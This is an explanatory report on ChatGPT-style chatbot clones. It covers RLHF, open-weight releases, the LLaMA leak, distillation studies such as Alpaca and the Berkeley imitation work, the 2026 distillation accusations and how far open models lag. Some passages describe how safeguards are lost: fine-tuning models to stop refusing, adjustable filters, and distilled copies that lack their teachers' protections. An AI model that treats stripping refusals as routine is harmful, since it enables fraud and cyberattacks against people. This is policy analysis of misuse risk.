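# ChatGPT-style chatbot clones, open and proprietary, and how their spread changes the risk of misuse

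## What ChatGPT clones are and how they came about

A ChatGPT clone is a chatbot that, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions, drafts text, writes code and converses in ordinary language. Large companies, start-ups, universities and volunteers all make them, and the term applies whether or not the makers copied anything from OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) describes its growth as a record for a technology product. By March 2023, WIRED was running the headline "Get Ready to Meet the ChatGPT Clones".

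Some clones run only on their makers' computers, while others are available for anyone to download, alter and run in private. Much of the argument about misuse depends on this difference, because it determines who can see what people do with a chatbot and who can stop them.

### How developers make a chatbot

Work on any such chatbot starts with a base model. Developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. After training, the weights are for practical purposes the model, since a copy of them and fairly standard software are enough to run it. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions in the same style, because the web is full of lists of questions.

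OpenAI published its method for turning a base model into an assistant about eight months before it released ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the company's base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts that they or OpenAI's customers had written. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 of these prompts with their answers. This kind of further training on a small set of examples is called fine-tuning.

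The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score estimating how much a contractor would like it. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) reported using the same methods with slight differences. The trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series.

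Contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Fine-tuning the largest model on example answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total cost of data and computing at a fraction of GPT-3's. Most of the cost of a chatbot was therefore in the base model. Anyone who could get a good base model for free could avoid that cost, and the early history of the clones is largely about how people did so.

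The same training also determines what a chatbot refuses to do, but the first version did this poorly. Ouyang and colleagues thought the greatest limitation of their models might be that they usually followed instructions even where this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, the fine-tuned models produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. OpenAI tried to train ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests and added a filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. The trained refusals are in the model's weights, so any copy of the model includes them, while the filter is a separate program that OpenAI runs.

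### Closed models, open weights and three kinds of clone

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer. Other people use it through the developer's app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training data and code used to produce the models. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares using a closed model to having a company control your dealings with a helper, and using an open-weight model to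 taking the helper home.

Ouyang and colleagues had already laid out the choice between these arrangements in early 2022. If a developer publishes the weights, they wrote, limiting harmful uses becomes difficult without regulation. If a few rich organisations keep the models to themselves, most people have no access. An API is a middle option, since the company can restrict what customers build, watch for misuse, cut off offenders and cap how much text anyone generates. But it is less transparent and gives more power to the company that sets the rules. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later, but that nobody can undo an open release.

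It helps to sort the clones by who runs them:

- **Hosted rivals** are chatbots that a company runs as a service on computers it controls. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek all belong here.
- **Open-weight models** are the downloadable files themselves, which a university, a business or a private person can run without telling the developer.
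- **Derivative models** are what people make by altering those files, for instance to improve a model's Swahili, to teach it tax law, or to stop it refusing requests. Many of their makers publish the result, and others then alter it again.

One company's work can fall into all three categories. DeepSeek runs an app and publishes weights, and it has no control over the altered versions that other people put online. The company could notice misuse of its app, which runs on its own computers, but only the owner of the machine running a downloaded copy could notice misuse of that copy. The owner may be a hosting firm rather than the user. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so many people who want one will rent it from a hosting firm, which could in principle monitor how they use it. Smaller models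 can run on a good home computer, without a hosting firm to monitor their use.

### Two staged releases that outsiders overtook

OpenAI had twice before tried to hold back a system while it studied the risks, and both times someone else released a comparable system before OpenAI had finished.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth that size. It feared misuse and wanted to see what people did with each version before releasing a larger one. Huang (2023) traces the results of this approach, called staged release, in *Open-source Language Models*. In June an undergraduate tried to replicate GPT-2 but ended up with a much weaker model, so copying it was not trivial. In August, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language modelling published a replica that predicted text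 about as well as the original. Their computing cost an estimated $50,000, which Google sponsored. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Huang concludes that the outsiders' efforts showed staged release was not particularly effective.

The second case was DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions and which OpenAI first previewed to users in April 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company had removed the most explicit material from the training data, taken steps against photorealistic faces of real people, and set up filters and human monitoring to catch forbidden requests. OpenAI widened access slowly. According to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), it started with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added 1,000 new users a week, launched a paid beta, and opened sign-up to everyone in September.

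Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, four months after OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2. As Willison (2022) observed in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the company "released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home; Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gives the memory requirement as 6.9 gigabytes. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and the model came with a safety filter that was on by default but whose settings users could readily adjust. People soon used the model to make pornographic fakes of real women, among other things. OpenAI's restrictions still constrained its own users, but from August they no longer determined what the public could do with this kind of technology.

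In 2022 it was not obvious how far the precedent set by image models would carry over to chatbots. Stable Diffusion fitted on one graphics card, but the leading language models were far too big for that. There were open language models of GPT-3's size. Meta had made one, OPT, available to researchers, and more than 1,200 volunteers had built another, BLOOM, using about $5 million worth of time on a French national supercomputer, but neither was an assistant. On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, Clark (2022) wrote in *Import AI 307* that the language models released so far had been trained either on too little data for their size or without human feedback. He reported that a group called CarperAI planned to release one trained with enough data and with human feedback. In his heading, he wrote that language models were now becoming a commodity, as image models had.

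### LLaMA and the first wave of open clones

The free base model came from Meta, partly through a leak. In late February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta's takedown requests had little effect. The company said it would keep sharing its research, according to *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023).

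In June, within months of the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask what risk assessment Meta had done. They granted that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws and keeps a few firms from dominating the field, but they said Meta should have foreseen the leak and had built in almost no protection. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished assistant and LLaMA was a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything. It is still relevant to misuse, because 4chan's users were downloading the base model.

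LLaMA had not been fine-tuned to work as a chatbot, but outsiders did this cheaply within weeks. Stanford's Alpaca came first, in March. At the end of that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) presented a chatbot that students and professors at several universities had made by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website. Training took one day on eight processors and cost around $300. The team advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", but the figure came from what it called a "fun and non-scientific" evaluation, in which GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, graded the answers to 80 questions. The team also found GPT-4 a poor judge of answers about mathematics and code, where Vicuna was weak. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna matched ChatGPT, but much better evidence that a small team with a few hundred dollars could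 produce a chatbot that passed for ChatGPT in casual conversation.

Open Assistant took a slower approach and recreated the human part of OpenAI's method. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers did the work that OpenAI had paid contractors to do. They wrote prompts, answered them in the role of the assistant, and ranked one another's answers. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. The data is biased towards English and Spanish, and towards a small number of very active volunteers who wrote a good share of it. The project released both data and code under a permissive licence, so from April 2023 anyone with a base model could train it on example answers and human rankings without hiring contractors.

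In June 2023, a week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that Meta would let businesses use the next version. The first LLaMA had leaked earlier that year, but Meta chose to release its later models openly, including Llama 3 in April 2024.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open-weight models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had only recently begun to sell such models and kept its own closed. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA of 2023. That month *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up by the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that K3 had gone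 straight into the top ten of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between anonymous answers.

K3 has slipped since, as newer closed models came out. For the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) ranked it 22nd, still the highest of any Chinese model, with its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro at 29th and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, at 30th. A Chinese test called SuperCLUE scores models on set tasks such as programming and mathematics instead of counting votes. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reported the test's November results, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model with 61.46 points, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 58.95 and GLM-5.3 with 50.66. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon came first overall with 73.62. The test covered only 19 models, and votes measure taste as much as ability, but both rankings put a Moonshot model ahead of the other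 Chinese open-weight models. The American companies OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer open-weight models.

This history raises three questions. The first is how, and how quickly, capabilities spread from the leading developers to everyone else. The second is why misuse gets harder to predict and limit as more people run more versions of these models. The third, and most disputed, is whether developers should slow the wide deployment of new systems while someone assesses the risks, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed.

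## How one chatbot is trained on another's answers

Vicuna's developers spent only around $300 turning a leaked base model into a chatbot because ChatGPT had already produced their training examples. Researchers call this method distillation. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar ones. The teacher's answers replace the examples that OpenAI paid contractors to write by hand.

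Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In the version that researchers described in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, not just from the word it chose. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its API doesn't give them the information they would need. They train on the finished text instead, and most people now call that distillation too.

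### Alpaca's recipe

Stanford's Alpaca, from March 2023, is the clearest early example because its makers published every step and what it cost. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues explain in *Alpaca* that a university group needed a strong base model and good examples of instructions with answers to make a chatbot. Meta's LLaMA had just provided the base model. To get the examples, the Stanford group used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series available to customers through its API.

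They began with 175 tasks that people had written for an earlier research project, each an instruction with its answer. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003 and had it write similar instructions, with answers. This produced 52,000 different examples for less than $500, or just under one cent each.

The group then fine-tuned LLaMA using a process like the first stage of OpenAI's own method. For each instruction, the training software compared LLaMA's predictions with the teacher's answer word by word and adjusted the weights to make the teacher's words more likely. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters, took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In total, the group paid less than 1.2 cents per example and had four times as many examples as OpenAI's contractors had written for fine-tuning GPT-3. The $600 doesn't include the cost of developing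 LLaMA and text-davinci-003, which Meta and OpenAI had already paid.

The group compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Several limits of the test weaken this evidence. The judges were the five student authors, who had built Alpaca and may have recognised its style. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The tasks were mostly everyday ones, such as writing emails and social media posts, and text-davinci-003 is slightly older than ChatGPT, which was not tested.

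Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test was limited, and noticed that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with its teacher. It gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. They allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models to develop competitors. They also considered not publishing, since the recipe would show everyone, including people with bad intentions, that a chatbot could be trained this way. They decided that the benefit to research outweighed this risk, and that also releasing the data and code would add little risk because the recipe was so simple.

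### What imitation copies and what it misses

By May 2023 quite a few people in the industry believed that cheap copies would soon leave closed models with no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief much more thoroughly than the makers of the copies had in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and two versions of LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on different amounts of ChatGPT's output, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They collected this material without paying OpenAI. About 50,000 conversations came from the website Vicuna's makers had used, and the rest came from a public dataset and from chat servers where people talked to ChatGPT bots.

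About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that people preferred the copies. The researchers had left out programming prompts, whose answers crowd workers can't check reliably.

The researchers also gave the models tests with definite answers: exam questions across many subjects, short programming problems, and factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. On every one of these, however, the copies trained on ChatGPT's conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

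In a second, narrower experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT a few short factual questions with answers, had it produce 6,000 more, and trained LLaMA on those alone. The scores below are the percentages of factual questions that each model answered with exactly the right words, and ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
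| Broad: conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow: 6,000 factual questions with answers | 22 | 27 |

Narrow training thus closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Some of that gain probably comes from the form of the answers, because a test that counts only exact matches favours a model that has learned to reply in a few words over a chatty one. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the drop in the middle row comes from a conflict between conversational training and the way the tests work. The broad copies may therefore not have forgotten anything, though they clearly hadn't learned much either.

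The crowd workers did not notice this because the student model had learned ChatGPT's style. That style appears in nearly every answer ChatGPT gives, so even a modest collection contains the same habits thousands of times, while any particular fact may appear once or not at all. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for ChatGPT when it answered the same questions again. The model picked up an authoritative tone even faster, going from 57% of answers to 99% after only 20 million tokens.

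A model's knowledge comes mostly from the training of the base model, which uses roughly a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on what it has already learned. It can also do harm, because a model trained on answers beyond its own knowledge may learn to guess. In one example from the study, a copy explained the difference between two algorithms in ChatGPT's style, with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, which is another reason to distrust the score it gave Vicuna.

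The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They tried only fairly simple ways of collecting examples, and they didn't use ChatGPT to grade a student model's attempts, which is another way to learn from it. Their conclusion also depended on the state of open base models in 2023. They wrote that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the behaviour of the other's chatbot.

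### Stronger students and more data

Open base models have improved greatly since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that became Alpaca, and on its release it scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. No amount of imitation would have brought a model as small as that LLaMA to the same level.

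The training examples have changed as well. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 produce worked solutions, which show a student model how to reach an answer as well as what one looks like. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it published R1, using 800,000 examples produced by R1 to train smaller open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts these examples at about 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used.

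The results were much better than in 2023, though they depended on the student's size and the subject. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A Qwen student with 32 billion parameters came fairly close, with 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Mathematical method seems to fit into a small model better than scientific knowledge does, which agrees with the 2023 finding that a copy can learn a narrow skill without its teacher's breadth.

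All the big developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and this is uncontroversial. The dispute is over companies that distil another developer's models.

### The allegations of 2026

American suspicions of Chinese firms date to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work in a memo sent to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026.

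Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, against Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the developers mostly targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks on its own, and that DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader, the role the reward model plays in OpenAI's method.

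Anthropic's later figures are larger. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators with ties to Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which can see its own traffic but not what customers do with the answers.

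In July, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was defending open-weight models at the same time and that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

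On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that distillation campaigns against American models "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had persuaded investors that a leading model could be cheap, left out the cost of the data it had taken from others.

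The advisory specifies which company used which model, but not all of its claims are equally well supported. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns and presented no direct evidence that it directed them. The same article lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can have contributed only to later versions. CyberScoop adds that the American companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over the material they trained on.

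In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless. It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, and it said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The timing argument has some force against the claim that a particular new model was copied, but a Chinese developer could have copied the previous generation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that after the September advisory an embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

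Chinese officials were less absolute in private. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, published in November 2026, describes a July meeting in Chengdu at which US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where someone had stolen intellectual property, but made no concrete promises.

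Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. These are perhaps better evidence than either government's statements, since Chinese researchers and companies wrote them for their own purposes. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Distillation isn't illegal, and Reuters found that Beijing encourages it in general as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. There is little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but people disagree about how much they gain from it.

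### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic is closer to the official's view, saying the Chinese firms' rapid advances depend in significant part on what they have extracted from American models. Anthropic has a stake in this question because it has long supported export controls on chips, and if Chinese progress comes from copying, that progress doesn't show that the controls have failed.

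In Interconnects, Lambert drew a more modest conclusion from Anthropic's February figures. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. If an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. Lambert thinks a collection of this size could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3, which he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of comparable examples. But he argues that volume is a crude measure, since researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He still wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the skills that Chinese developers add to their base models.

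His main reason is that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning to train their best models. They first use examples to get a model started on a kind of task. Then comes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. The model makes many attempts, software checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a developer can't buy them from a competitor, and producing them takes most of the computing. As this stage has grown, copied examples have come to account for a smaller share of the final performance, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

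There Lambert also disputes one of the government's claims. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3 as a teacher, given when the two models appeared. Other dates support this. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Fable and Mythos models on 12 June, and that Anthropic responded by switching them off worldwide. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. These dates don't rule out some late use of Fable's answers or settle what Moonshot learned from older Claude models. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that the makers of open models have had trouble getting good results from the newest ones.

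Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further. He argues that copied examples help get reinforcement learning started, but that the large gains come afterwards and a developer can manage without the examples. DeepSeek showed that this is possible when it trained a version alongside R1 that had no worked examples and learned to reason purely from its own attempts, though less efficiently and with some odd habits. Millidge also denies that Western companies do anything fundamentally different. They pay firms such as Scale and Surge billions of dollars for human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he considers distillation from people. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work.

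Both men have a stake in distillation too. Lambert builds open models using other models' output, and Millidge says that Zyphra distils. Millidge also concedes more than he seems to intend. If Chinese firms copy from models because it is far cheaper than hiring experts, losing access would raise their costs and slow them down, even if it wouldn't stop them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate how far distillation can make up for having less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined. The savings from distillation look huge on single tests, but the evidence is patchier across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as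 an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from and do only slightly worse on many tests, though they tend to be weak on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI guesses, weakly by its own account, that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to an estimate that Hindustan Times cites. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the effect in months. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told his staff in July that it would not use distillation to improve its models, because a firm that copies can approach the leaders but hardly overtake them. He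 admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

These estimates differ less than the rhetoric does. A several-fold saving in computing is a big help to a firm that is short of chips, but it is far too small to justify calling distillation the core of these companies' work. Anthropic's latest countermeasures may soon provide more evidence. The company says they have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it doesn't expect this to last. If Chinese models keep pace through 2027 anyway, Lambert and Millidge will look right. If the models fall behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because the US government is also tightening its limits on chips.

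Whether a copy ever outperforms the model it learned from matters less for misuse. Someone who wants a model to write fraudulent emails or attack code doesn't need it to be good at everything, and both the Berkeley experiments and Epoch AI's analysis suggest that a single skill is much easier to copy than a wide range of skills.

### Whether safeguards come with the skills

A model trained on another chatbot's answers easily picks up its way of answering, including how it refuses. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by giving such models the beginnings of texts that tend to draw offensive continuations from a language model. The more ChatGPT output a model had trained on, the less toxic its text became, because it learned to decline much as ChatGPT does. The models thus acquired some of the habits that OpenAI had put a good deal of work into, without their developers having to repeat that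 work.

This result doesn't carry over easily to the campaigns of 2026. The Berkeley copies learned from ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT sometimes refused. A developer that gathers millions of solutions to programming tasks will collect few refusals, so its student learns to program but has few examples of refusing. Programming skill is as useful for breaking into a computer as for building a website. The toxicity test also measured offensive language, not help with serious crimes. According to Anthropic, models that rivals build in this way are unlikely to keep the protections that American companies have developed against dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this, but the claim is certainly true of filters, monitoring and account closures, which a student can't learn from a model's answers.

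Taori and colleagues, who made Alpaca, faced this problem immediately. They wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and they had to add a content filter from OpenAI and a hidden text watermark to their public demonstration. They knew that neither would restrain people who had the model's weights or followed the training recipe themselves. They later took the demonstration down, citing its running costs and the inadequacy of the filters.

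What a finished copy refuses depends largely on what its new developer teaches it, and that developer may have priorities different from the original developer's. Some of the requests that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek had Claude answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways Chinese censors would accept, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

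## How soon freely available models match the leading ones

Distillation is one of several reasons the makers of open-weight models stay close behind the leaders. They also use published ideas, train at lower cost than before, and build on base models that someone else has already paid to train. Users also benefit, because running a model of a given ability takes less and less hardware.

### Catching up without distillation

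OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, and Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) credits R1 with setting off a wave of open-weight releases from other Chinese companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in each generation of models since 2022. A leading company finds a better way to train and pulls ahead, then its competitors work out what it did and build it into their own models. The first company had to find out whether the idea would work, which its competitors already know. Once one of them publishes its method, as DeepSeek did, the rest can start from the paper.

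Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took a little over a quarter of that. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, where GPT-4 scored 126. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart on the same index. Distillation may explain some of the reduction in computation, and better design explains some too. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that two changes to the network's structure made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2.

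Developers can also improve a model substantially without training a new base model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot similarly made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further on tasks from hundreds of fields. Outsiders can also fine-tune the published weights for a specialised task, in hours on a single high-end graphics processor according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. An open model's score on the day of its release may therefore understate what people later get out of it.

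The hardware needed for a given level of ability has shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less. Prices have also fallen. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a calculation by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that output of roughly GPT-4's quality cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now.

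The strongest open models have grown far too big for a home computer. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 if stored less precisely, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Mozilla's suggested set-up for the earlier K3 has at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Someone who can rent a large cluster may therefore be a few months behind the leaders, while someone with a good gaming computer is probably closer to a year behind.

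### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract one release date from the other. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

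The length of the gap depends on whether it is measured to a model's launch or to the release of its weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to release the weights later. Using the launch date gives a gap of 53 days instead of 64. The later date matters more for misuse because outsiders could not run their own copies until the weights were released. This method shows how long open models took to match an older closed model, but not how long today's leading models will stay ahead.

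A single test makes a poor yardstick, so some researchers first combine many tests into one measure of ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a technique from school examinations. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

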